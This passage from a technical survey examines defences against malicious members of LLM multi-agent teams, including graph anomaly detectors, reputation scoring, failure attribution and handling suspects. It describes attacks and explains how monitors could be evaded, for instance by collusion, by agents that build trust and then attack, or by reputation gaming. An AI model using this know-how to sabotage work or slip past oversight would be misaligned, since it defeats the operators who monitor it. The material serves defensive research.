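where *c* is the covariance between the two sets of scores. If both methods tend to find the same members unusual, *c* is positive and the token scores reinforce the message scores. If they disagree, *c* is negative and reverses the token scores. This matters because a few striking words can pull the token-level theme towards the malicious members. With tool attacks in a tree, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.996. Using only whole messages lowered it to 0.91, and simply averaging the two scores lowered it to 0.48.

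Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains only on honest runs. It learns to match members with the theme of their own discussion rather than the theme of another discussion. The table gives the range of AUROC that Pan and colleagues measured over the four structures with GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions, CSQA | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
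| Malicious instructions, MMLU | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Malicious instructions, GSM8K | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Tool attack | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, PoisonRAG | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, CSQA | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

XG-Guard nearly closes the gap to the detector with labels. The gain is large on school mathematics, where BlindGuard was sometimes close to guessing.

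The evidence for the explanations is weaker, since it consists of a few examples. In these, the highest-scoring words were used to press teammates to accept a claim or to try to look up personal details, which an operator would want to know about. XG-Guard sometimes also highlighted punctuation marks, because the encoder's vector for a comma carries some of the meaning of the surrounding words. No single word is suspicious in the coder's argument for the seven-day link, so highlighting words would probably not help there.

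### Tracing influence back from the result

A member can write unusual messages that the other members ignore, or ordinary ones that change the team's decision. In *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore score each member by how much it contributed to that decision.

They give each member one node per round and draw links from each round to the next. A separate language model compares each message with what the recipient then wrote. It scores the link 1 if the message supported the recipient's output, −1 if the two contradict each other, and 0 if the message made little difference. In the last round, a member gets a score of 1 if it agrees with the team's decision and −1 if it doesn't. The method then works backwards:

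Score(*i*) = (1/*k*<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> × Score(*j*),

where *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the score of the link from *i* to *j* and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of nodes that received a message from *i*. Each member's total is its average over all rounds. The monitor flags a member if its total differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average.

If the first coder argues for the seven-day link for two rounds and nobody agrees, it scores −1 in both rounds and each honest member scores 1. Its average difference from the others is 2, so the monitor flags it. An honest member's average difference is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

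Wu and colleagues also expect a successful attacker to have an unusually high score, but their threshold could miss it. If the coder's first message persuades everyone, the coder scores 1 in both rounds. The honest members score −1 in the first round, because their messages contradict what everyone wrote next, and 1 in the second. They average 0 and the coder averages 1, a difference of only 1. A threshold of 1 would catch the coder, but an honest member that persuaded the whole team to drop the seven-day link would get the same scores.

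The tests used GPT-4o, 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects, and a single attack, which made a member argue logically for wrong answers.

| | Team of peers | Team with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 89% | 88% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 76% | 79% |
| With node evaluation | 86% | 87% |
| With G-Safeguard | 85% | 86% |
| With AgentXposed | 84% | 82% |
| Malicious members detected by node evaluation | 91% | 93% |
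| Malicious members detected by G-Safeguard | 87% | 89% |

The Challenger and Inspector, the two remedies from the 2024 study of faulty agents, reached 80 to 82%. With 500 questions per entry, the one-point lead over G-Safeguard in accuracy could easily be chance. The four-point lead in detection is less likely to be chance, but it is still small.

Node evaluation also takes more compute than the other designs, because a language model has to score every link. Five members who all write to one another have 20 links per round, and 80 members would have 6,320.

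### Simulating a message before delivery

All the designs so far act after a member has written something harmful. By then, a coding agent may already have sent a password to an outsider. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge a message before its recipient acts on it.

SAIGuard represents each member's role, memory, tools and past messages as a vector. It adds the incoming message's vector to the recipient's, and zeros to everyone else's. A graph neural network then mixes the vectors for two rounds to roughly simulate how the message would affect the team. The simulation doesn't run the members' language models, so it estimates changes in their vectors rather than what they would write. SAIGuard then pools the simulated vectors into one vector for the whole team.

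SAIGuard checks whether the result is normal with a decoder, a second network trained on honest runs to reconstruct these vectors. The decoder should reconstruct unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error is a warning sign. SAIGuard flags the message if the error for the team or for any single member exceeds its threshold.

The threshold depends on the errors in harmless runs. Take five harmless errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their median is 3. Their distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of these distances is 1. With a sensitivity setting of 3, the threshold is

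3 + 3 × 1.4826 × 1 = 7.45.

The factor 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation when errors follow a bell curve. Using medians keeps one odd run from distorting the threshold. If the largest harmless error were 50 instead of 5, the threshold would still be 7.45, while a threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations would be about 69.

If errors followed a bell curve, a harmless error would exceed such a threshold about 0.13% of the time. SAIGuard makes nine comparisons for a team of eight, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 1.2% if the comparisons were independent. The true rate may well be higher because these errors are squared distances, which tend to include more large values than a bell curve does.

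Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard on teams of eight with three attacks per run. They added a fourth kind of attack, in which someone alters messages between honest members. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four structures.

| Defence | Malicious instructions | Tool attack | False memories | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% |
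| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

SAIGuard's lead over the other detectors comes mostly from its results on false memories and tool attacks, probably partly because its task was easier. When it detected malicious input to a member, it replaced the input with a harmless version before the member responded. The other detectors had to identify the compromised member from what it wrote afterwards. A company can screen input this way if the attack arrives from outside, but not if the member learned its goal in training, or if the company bought a finished team and cannot read the role instructions.

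The older detectors also did much worse in this paper than in earlier tests. With BlindGuard in place, attacks using false memories from PoisonRAG succeeded 7 to 10% of the time in BlindGuard's own paper and about 40% of the time in this one. The undefended teams were also more vulnerable in this paper, so these figures are weak evidence of how either detector would perform in another company's team.

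### What the 51.78% measures

Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a pilot study. They ran a team of six on the same task twice, once normally and once with a tool attack on one member. They then measured how much each member's state changed, using

deviation = ‖*s*<sub>attacked</sub> − *s*<sub>normal</sub>‖ / ‖*s*<sub>normal</sub>‖ × 100%.

No member deviated by more than 3.00%, but the team's combined state deviated by 51.78%. The researchers conclude that small local disturbances add up through communication, and that a monitor must therefore look at the whole team.

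Adding up small changes cannot produce this gap by itself. If the combined state were simply the members' vectors placed end to end, it could not deviate by more than 3%. If it were their sum or average, the pilot's 51.78% deviation would require the vectors to nearly cancel out, so that the length of their sum was less than 6% of their lengths added together. For example, if two members' states are 100 and −98, their sum is 2. Raising the first to 101 changes that member's state by 1% and the sum by 50%.

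Shi and colleagues do not say how they combined the states in the pilot, so the 51.78% may largely reflect a small denominator. It does not measure harm. The pilot also does not compare two harmless runs. Language models rarely write the same thing twice, and if two harmless runs also differed by 50%, the figure would be useless for detection.

On the PoisonRAG dataset, SAIGuard detected hazardous messages with an F1 of 98.68%. F1 fell to 95.95% without the simulation and to 97.76% without training on the team's combined state. Both components help, but most of the detection performance on this dataset doesn't depend on them.

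### Failures shown in experiments

Turning messages into vectors cannot make malicious text easier to distinguish from honest text. Any rule applied to a vector is also a rule applied to the original text, so Hu and Wang's limit still holds, and the vector may lose details that would have helped. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) measured how well vectors separate malicious from honest text. When malicious text resembled honest text, their measure fell from 0.94 to 0.60 in the first round and to 0.50 by the third.

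BlindGuard did better against one attempt to evade it. When Miao and colleagues had malicious members imitate honest reasoning, its AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84. They describe the imitation as a simple strategy, though, and they also found malicious members that BlindGuard missed. These members stayed on topic and raised plausible caveats, much like the members in Xie and colleagues' study that argue for a worse option or delay the work.

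As a false claim spreads, its source becomes harder to identify because honest members that repeat the claim start to resemble it. *PropGuard* tries to recover the path the claim took. It builds one graph from the members' responses to estimate risk quickly, and another from their full states to trace influence across members and rounds.

Honest but unusual members can also look malicious. On a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in homework, BlindGuard flagged honest members because they gave only a calculation or made an extra assumption. Miao and colleagues describe such cases but don't report how often they occur.

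Honest members are likely to look abnormal more often in a coding team. In most of the tests, all members answered the same question, so an honest member had good reason to sound like the others. A planner's schedule and a tester's error log differ even when both members are honest. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on teams with different roles and identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy, but the agents were still answering CSQA and MMLU questions. Comparing each member with its own past behaviour, or with others in the same role, might work better than comparing a tester with a planner.

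### Failures argued but not yet demonstrated

Several malicious members could make one another look normal. If the second coder in the worked example also wrote messages with the vector (0, 5), the first coder's similarity to the others would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, while the honest planner's would fall from 0.65 to 0.45. If the tester did the same, the three malicious members would each score 0.50 and the two honest ones 0.25, so the detector would flag the honest members. XG-Guard has the same weakness, because its theme represents honest behaviour only if most members are honest.

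Node evaluation could fail even when only a minority of members are malicious. Suppose a team of eight has three malicious members who each score −1, while the honest members each score 1, the clearest separation possible. Each malicious member's score then differs from the other seven by an average of 5 × 2/7 = 1.43. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so the monitor would flag nobody. A company could lower the threshold for larger teams, but it would have to guess how many members might collude.

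Experiments have not confirmed that collusion defeats these detectors. When Miao and colleagues had three malicious members coordinate to mislead the detector, the attack success rate after three rounds with BlindGuard was 17 to 19% in the chain, star and random structures, compared with 31 to 36% without a defence. But these members were still arguing for a wrong answer, so their messages contained something to detect. Two coders who each write half of a security flaw, as in *ORBIT*, might both look normal, and a dataset of quiz questions cannot test for that.

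It is also unclear how well the detectors work when a team's structure changes. Wu and colleagues argue that G-Safeguard needs retraining for each new structure. Wang and colleagues' results contradict this for teams whose structure differs from one run to the next, since a detector trained on teams of eight members worked on teams of 80. They infer, but did not test, that it would also work when links change constantly during a run. Wu and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing defences in such changing teams.

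Every design also requires a record of which members are in contact. An operator's graph would not have contained the links that OpenAI's agents formed through their improvised message board.

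## Scoring members by reputation and cross-checking

Graph detectors assess each discussion without considering earlier ones. A company that keeps the same agents for months can also use the quality of each agent's past work to decide how much weight to give its statements. Online marketplaces treat their sellers similarly.

In a reputation system, a judge rates each member's contribution to a task, and the system updates that member's score. On the next task, the system either weights members' answers by their scores or excludes the lowest-scoring members.

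### From a judgement to a weight

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every member at 0.5. After each task, a judge model gives the team's result a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's contribution *c*. A member's score *s* then becomes

*s* × (1 + η*cr*),

where η controls how fast scores change. If the team delivers a bad page (*r* = −1), the first coder contributed 0.6, the tester contributed 0.1 and η is 0.5, the coder drops to 0.35 and the tester only to 0.475.

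Credibility scoring can work even when most members are malicious, because the judge is outside the team. With three malicious members out of five, the scores raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5% for teams using Qwen2.5. But replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with a 3-billion-parameter model cut that accuracy by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often misjudged the results. A single small agent solved 32% of 50 problems before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 12 to 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that if a task needs a much stronger judge, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task.

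Lowering a member's weight reduces its influence by more than one might expect. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model from sociology in which each member's opinion mixes its own starting view with the views of those it listens to. If ψ is how open honest members are to others, and *w* is the weight they give to an attacker that never changes its mind, the attacker's share in their final opinion in a team of peers is

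ψ*w* / (1 − ψ(1 − *w*)).

If one of five peers is an attacker, ψ = 0.8, and the honest members listen equally to everyone else, each gives the attacker a weight *w* of 0.25. The attacker's share is then 50%, because the honest members also pass its view on to one another. Reducing *w* to 0.05 lowers the share to 17%. In a centralized team with a malicious coordinator, however, the other members hear only from the coordinator, so its share is 80% and changing the weights makes no difference.

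### SentinelNet

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected member its own copy of a detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, instead of relying on one central judge. In each round of discussion, the detector reads the question, a summary of the discussion so far and every response, and gives each response a credit score. The member then blacklists the *k* lowest-scoring colleagues and ignores them for the rest of the discussion. Blacklisted members can still talk to members that have not blacklisted them.

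The detector learned from more than 100,000 pairs of responses taken from simulated attacks. In each pair, one response led to the correct answer and the other did not. Training makes the detector score the good response higher by minimising

−log σ(*R*<sub>good</sub> − *R*<sub>bad</sub>), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>).

This loss is 0.13 when the good response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Feng and Pan add a second term to make the scores reflect factual accuracy, but as written it rewards the detector for scoring a member's response above the reference answer rather than close to it.

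The training attacks came from three settings.

| Attack | Team | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious members use rhetoric to argue for a wrong answer | 3 honest, 2 malicious, all in contact | 5 |
| A malicious member exploits the communication structure | 4 honest, 1 malicious, five structures | 6 |
| An attacker intercepts messages and inserts false information | 3 honest, 2 malicious | 3 |

The tests used larger teams, with five honest members and three malicious ones, on six sets of questions. SentinelNet classified 85.9 to 92.1% of members correctly, against 68 to 73% for G-Safeguard, the graph detector trained on labelled attacks. AgentSafe, which Feng and Pan describe as safety guidelines in the members' prompts plus cross-checks between agents, reached 74 to 79%. Calling every member honest would have scored 62.5%, only slightly below G-Safeguard. SentinelNet missed 9 to 14% of the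 attackers and wrongly flagged 8 to 13% of honest members. On school mathematics, it missed about half as many attackers as G-Safeguard. The paper's abstract reports detection "close to 100%" within two rounds, which these figures don't support.

SentinelNet added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to discussions of 27 to 30 seconds, or about 5%. Feng and Pan give no times for the other two systems. The added time would grow quickly in a large team, because every protected member scores every other one.

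By the third round, teams with SentinelNet answered 90 to 94% of questions correctly under the three attacks used in training and 83 to 88% under three others, compared with 97 to 98% without an attack. Feng and Pan call the second group stronger attacks, but the detector had also never seen them, so it isn't clear whether their strength or their unfamiliarity explains the lower accuracy. Unfamiliar subjects were less of a problem, as the detector did best on medical questions, which were not in its training data.

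SentinelNet detects bad answers rather than malice, so an honest member that makes a mistake can be blacklisted too. The blacklist grows even when no member is malicious. With *k* = 1, a protected member then ignores one honest member after the first round and possibly three after the third. Because all members use the same detector, they will tend to blacklist the same honest member.

### Members that behave well first and attack later

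Language models can identify reliable peers from their track records fairly well, but a malicious member can earn a good record on purpose. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to pick the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On harder science questions, two small models did so only 40 to 52.5% of the time, though this was well above the 25% expected from guessing.

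*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the danger with a geometry problem. Seven honest members correctly give the centre of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9 as (3, −1), while three malicious members with strong records give (3, 1). If each honest member has a weight of 0.1 and each malicious one 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. An unweighted vote would have gone 7 to 3 for the right answer, so the reputation system caused the failure. With this seven-to-three split, the attackers win whenever each has more than 7/3 times an honest member's weight.

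One response is to make trust rise slowly and fall quickly. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a member's trust as *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* grows with each safe action and *b* grows much faster with each unsafe one. A long record of safe actions still protects an attacker. The table assumes that *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, that each safe action adds 1 to *a*, and that each attack adds 10 to *b*. The system removes a member when its trust falls below 0.3.

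| Safe actions before the first attack | Trust after one attack | Attacks in a row before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 24 |

In the DynaTrust paper's case study, a malicious coder mixed attacks with honest work from early on, but its trust score did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69. Besides removing members, DynaTrust can block an attack while the attacker is still on the team. A small model screens every instruction that one member sends another, and a jury of trusted members votes on the doubtful ones.

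Across four agent frameworks and five models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. Removing members at the first failed check blocked slightly more attacks, 94.8%, but raised false alarms to 15.3% and cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.4% to 66.5%. Tolerating an occasional failed check therefore let through only slightly more attacks in this test. But the attacks came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, which are much easier to recognise than an argument for seven-day reset links.

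### MiniRep's remedy

Zhang and colleagues keep the record but also check the current answer before anyone's vote counts. Their system, MiniRep, estimates an answer's quality *q* from how well it agrees with the other answers and from the verdict of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A second, very small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. Leaving aside some further penalties, MiniRep changes a member's historical weight to

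*w* × exp(3(*q* − *q*<sub>median</sub>) − 8*ρ*),

where *ρ* measures suspicion. In the circle example, let the honest answers have a quality of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4. Even with no suspicion at all, each malicious weight falls from 0.3 to 0.09, and the right answer wins by 0.7 to 0.27.

MiniRep also limits the combined weight of members that run on the same model, since their outputs are not independent. A group of *m* such members with equal weights counts as at most 1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1) members, so three count as at most 1.11. If the three malicious members share a model and everyone else runs on a different one, this rule alone cuts their total weight from 0.9 to 0.33.

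The limit can also work against honest members. If the seven honest members share one model and the three attackers share another, the honest total falls to 0.12 and the wrong answer wins again. A company that runs all ten members on the same model would get no protection, because the limit would shrink every weight by the same proportion and the wrong answer would keep its lead.

Finally, MiniRep keeps a score for each member's recent quality that falls faster than it rises. A bad answer moves the score 30% of the way towards that answer's quality, while a good answer moves it only 8%. A member at 0.80 that submits an answer of quality 0.20 drops to 0.62, and then needs 27 answers of its usual quality to get back within 0.02 of its earlier score. If MiniRep flags an answer as suspicious, it also sharply reduces the member's weight for the next few tasks. Unlike in DynaTrust, a long history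 of good answers barely softens the fall in recent quality.

### Results on mathematics and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ten-member teams, each with three malicious members, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. They combined four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which members were malicious, and seven attacks, giving 112 conditions per dataset. For each entry, the table compares MiniRep with whichever of seven other ways of combining answers did best.

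| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best other method | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions (naming emotions), exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

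On MATH, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. Its lead was about 7.5 points with or without an attack, so much of it seems to come from choosing better answers in general. MiniRep lost 4.8 points on MATH when attacked, while the best rival under attack lost only 0.9. In teams of weaker models, its lead disappeared (35.7% against 36.0%). The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 problems, so they are much weaker evidence than 112 separate experiments.

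Identifying the attackers contributed little. MiniRep's detector flagged about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and 10% in programming, and it wrongly flagged about 9% and 5% of the other answers. The quality check contributed much more, rating 98% of malicious MATH answers as poor. It also rated about 45% of the other MATH answers as poor, many of which were probably wrong rather than malicious. MiniRep can therefore protect a team's answer without identifying which member the company should investigate.

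To test members that behave well at first, Zhang and colleagues had the attackers work honestly for 30 tasks and, in one version, attack on every task after that. In programming, with mostly strong models, this cut the score of a simple majority vote from 83% to between 45 and 48%. MiniRep scored 81 or 82%, but a plain running average of each member's past quality already scored 77 to 80%, since an attacker that misbehaves on every task soon ruins its record. The test doesn't cover a coder that waits for the password page and attacks once. In that case, only the check of the current answer could help.

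The test conditions were favourable in other ways. Members never discussed their answers, so the attackers couldn't persuade anyone. MiniRep could flag at most three of the ten members as suspicious, which was exactly the number of attackers.

### What a reputation system needs

A record is useful only if the member keeps the same identity. In an open marketplace, an agent with a bad record can register again under a new name, or register many names that recommend one another (a Sybil attack). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when many recommendations come from one source. A company that starts its own agents can do this easily, but agents created for a single task have no earlier record. The company could instead keep a record for each combination of model, instructions and tools. This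 would expose a combination that was badly designed or sold with a hidden goal, but not a coding agent that a malicious web page has just taken over, because that agent would share the good record of earlier agents with the same setup.

MiniRep also assumes that the operator knows which members share a model. A company knows this about agents it set up itself, but the seller of a finished team may not disclose it.

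Like the graph detectors, SentinelNet and MiniRep suit teams whose members all answer the same question. In a team with different roles, MiniRep cannot compare a member's quality with a median or check its answer against a majority. Even agents solving the same programming problem may each write a different correct program, so three identical wrong programs can outnumber any single correct version. This is probably why the majority vote did so badly in MiniRep's programming test. Scoring by agreement would also penalise an honest member who is alone in objecting.

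Separate scores for each kind of work would be fairer, but most members would have too few past jobs of each kind. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies systems that fill the gap with evidence from related skills. A member's estimated skill is then a weighted average of its results, with related jobs counting for less, say a tenth as much. Suppose one reviewer has averaged 0.9 over 20 security reviews, and a newcomer has never done one but has a perfect score on a single easy, related job. The newcomer's estimate is (0.1 × 1)/0.1 = 1, so it gets the next security review. The discount cancels out because the newcomer has no other evidence. In the paper's experiment, an attacker exploited this with one fabricated job, and the chosen agent's skill was 0.94 below the best available agent's on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring related jobs for members with no direct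 experience limits the attack, though an attacker can still get around this with some extra effort.

The judges must be honest too. DynaTrust assumes that most of its jurors are honest, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that colluding members who dominate one area of expertise could approve one another's instructions. MiniRep uses a judge from outside the team, but its quality score depends partly on agreement among the members, so a malicious majority could raise its own scores.

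A company can rely less on judges by checking work against facts. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) updates trust using program tests or checked mathematical answers where these exist, and a separate judge model otherwise. Abedini and colleagues set members' weights by regularly giving them questions with known answers. For the coding team, the company could add old changes with known flaws to the reviewer's work and count how many flaws the reviewer catches. This would expose a careless reviewer, but a malicious one could catch every planted flaw and still approve a change it wants to let through.

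For the riskiest parts of a job, the company could get two answers to compare by having both coders write the same function independently. If one coder's reset links expire after an hour and the other's after seven days, a simple test will reveal the difference, even if neither coder has a track record. This doubles the work on that function, and the check fails if both coders run on the same model and make the same mistake.

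## False alarms, blame and what to do with a suspect

Every monitor described so far sometimes flags honest work, and a team gives it many opportunities to do so. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and each of the coding team's five members sends 20 messages per job. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless job is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.63, or 63%.

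A single agent that sends 20 messages would cause a false alarm in 18% of jobs. To lower the team's false alarm rate to 5%, the company would have to cut the rate per message to about 0.05%, and the monitor would then miss more sabotage.

The errors will probably cluster, because one unusual file can make many messages look suspicious. The average is still one false flag per job, but fewer jobs have any. If the monitor always flagged or passed messages in blocks of ten, only 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 9.6% of harmless jobs would have a false alarm, each with at least ten flags. A company can therefore save its staff some work by treating all the flags from one job as a single alarm.

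### Most alarms are false when sabotage is rare

Suppose a monitor judges whole jobs, catching 90% of malicious ones and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. If one team in 1,000 has a malicious member, 100,000 jobs would turn out as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious member present | 90 | 10 |
| All members honest | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half of alarms to be correct.

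People cannot easily sort the true alarms from the false ones. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three AI engineers marked the faulty steps in records of teams at work. The records averaged 33 steps, and each engineer needed about 31 minutes per record. At that pace, one engineer would spend about 2,600 hours on the 5,085 alarms, or 29 hours for every malicious job among them.

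A second automatic check on the flagged jobs would help. If it also caught 90% of malicious jobs and flagged 5% of harmless ones, 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so 24% of alarms would be correct. But this assumes the two checks make independent errors. A second language model reading the same messages would probably flag the same unusual but harmless jobs, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a test of the finished program.

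### Finding the member responsible

Even a correct alarm about a job may not identify the malicious member. Suppose the first coder falsely claims, as in the earlier example, that the web framework already limits reset requests. The planner copies this into the plan, the second coder leaves the limit out of the server code, and the tester drops the matching test. When someone later floods a customer's mailbox with reset emails, the fault is in the second coder's file, and the first coder's message is dozens of steps back.

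Researchers call the search for the culprit failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, with failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. A method has to name both the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed:

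*t*\* = min { *t* : step *t* is wrong, and correcting it turns failure into success }.

In the example, this is the first coder's message, if the second coder would have written the limit without it. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the exact step, because each agent usually takes many steps. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, a method can point to the wrong step and still name the right agent. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) was markedly less accurate at naming the step than at naming the agent.

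*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the best results to date. Its system first builds a graph of which steps used which earlier ones, such as a calculation that used a retrieved number. It then picks out steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where their errors came from and which later steps adopted or corrected them. Finally, a language model compares these candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

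In one example, a team had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked the film in tenth place and used the eleventh instead, so DeFA attributed the error to step 16.

Deng and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting one controlled error into a successful run and keeping only the runs where the team then failed, so the culprit is known for certain. The table shows results with the language model GLM-5.2 doing all the analysis.

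| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: right step | Pro: right agent | Pro: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole record once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| CockpitHAT, a panel of model analysts | 63.6% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, a new model that only reads the record finds the exact step hardly more often than the best methods of 2025 did. It is often close, though: counting answers within one step of the error raises its score from 17.9% to 46.7%. The same method finds nearly 70% of the errors on Who&When Pro, perhaps because a single error inserted into an otherwise successful run stands out more than one of several natural mistakes. Planted sabotage is similar in this respect, but the inserted errors were not designed to escape notice. The figures for agents on Pro also come from only 89 runs, so the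 85.4% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

These methods start from a run that is known to have failed. If a company used one on every alarm in the earlier example, the method would also name a suspect in each of the 4,995 harmless jobs. Even if it were right in 72.3% of the malicious jobs, only about 65 of 5,085 accusations would be correct. Checking every alarm would also take many language-model calls. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes an alternative that writes no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

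### When several members share the blame

When several members contribute to a failure, the definition of a decisive error can give an arbitrary answer or none. In the earlier example of leaked passwords, one coder recorded every request in full and the other made the folder of records public. Undoing either change would have prevented the leak, so under the definition the blame falls on whoever acted first. If each coder had instead added a separate fatal flaw, the job would still have failed after correcting one, and no step would count as decisive. The definition also can't identify a tester that only delays the team, because the delay doesn't cause a failure.

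Some benchmarks contain more than one error per run. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), Aegis-Bench has 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run. Researchers know which errors they inserted, but when failures occur naturally, even experts disagree about which steps were at fault. In a study by In and colleagues, three engineers marked the steps they thought had caused failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, all three agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The engineers often had different ideas of how the team of agents should have worked. For example, one might expect agents to search the web first, while another might think it fine to start by writing code.

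In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks accept only one answer where several are reasonable. They asked each model three times which steps had caused a failure, and ranked the steps by how many of its answers included them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched one made the same way from the engineers' answers. On records from a hand-built team, random rankings scored 0.13, the best single model 0.44, and a combination of three different models 0.50. But disputed labels can't explain all the errors on the older benchmarks, because DeFA still missed a fifth of the steps on Who&When Pro, where the cause is known.

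This disagreement matters less to a company that suspects sabotage. Experts may differ on whether the planner should have checked the first coder's claim, but whether the coder was following a hidden instruction is a question of fact. Investigators could use a ranked list of doubtful steps to decide where to look for that instruction, without settling who was most at fault.

### Separating the source from infected members

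A monitor that flags everyone who repeats the false claim about reset requests would flag most of the team. Removing them all would end the project. Removing only the tester, who repeated it last, would leave the source in place. Yang and colleagues list several recent defences, including INFA-Guard, CASPIAN, From Spark to Fire and PropGuard, that trace harmful influence from member to member instead of only looking for suspicious individuals. They do not compare how accurately these defences distinguish the source from the members it infected.

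The order of messages is a useful clue but can mislead. The first member to state a false claim may have read it on a malicious web page or been answering a colleague's leading question. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the path as a graph, with a node for each message, memory entry, tool result or action, and a link wherever one depended on another. They add that the graph doesn't prove what caused what, so researchers should test the suspected path by replaying the run with part of that path removed.

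In the coding team, the company could copy the second coder's session, delete the planner's message about the framework, and let the copy continue. If the copy writes the missing limit in 19 of 20 attempts, the message was almost certainly the reason for leaving it out. The company can then work backwards to the planner and the first coder. If the first coder keeps making the claim after the company deletes every colleague's message, the cause lies in its instructions, its training or something it read. An honest coder with a mistaken belief would behave the same way, so finding the source by replay does not show malice.

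Published evaluations rarely contain the records this would require. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 cover the full course of a run, and only one of those includes an explicit graph of how events depended on one another.

### Removing or redirecting a suspect

Xie and colleagues compared removing a suspected member from the team with redirecting it. In redirection, the defence poses as the client and reminds the member of its role and the team's task over several turns of conversation. This requires no access to the member's settings, so even a customer who bought a finished team could use it.

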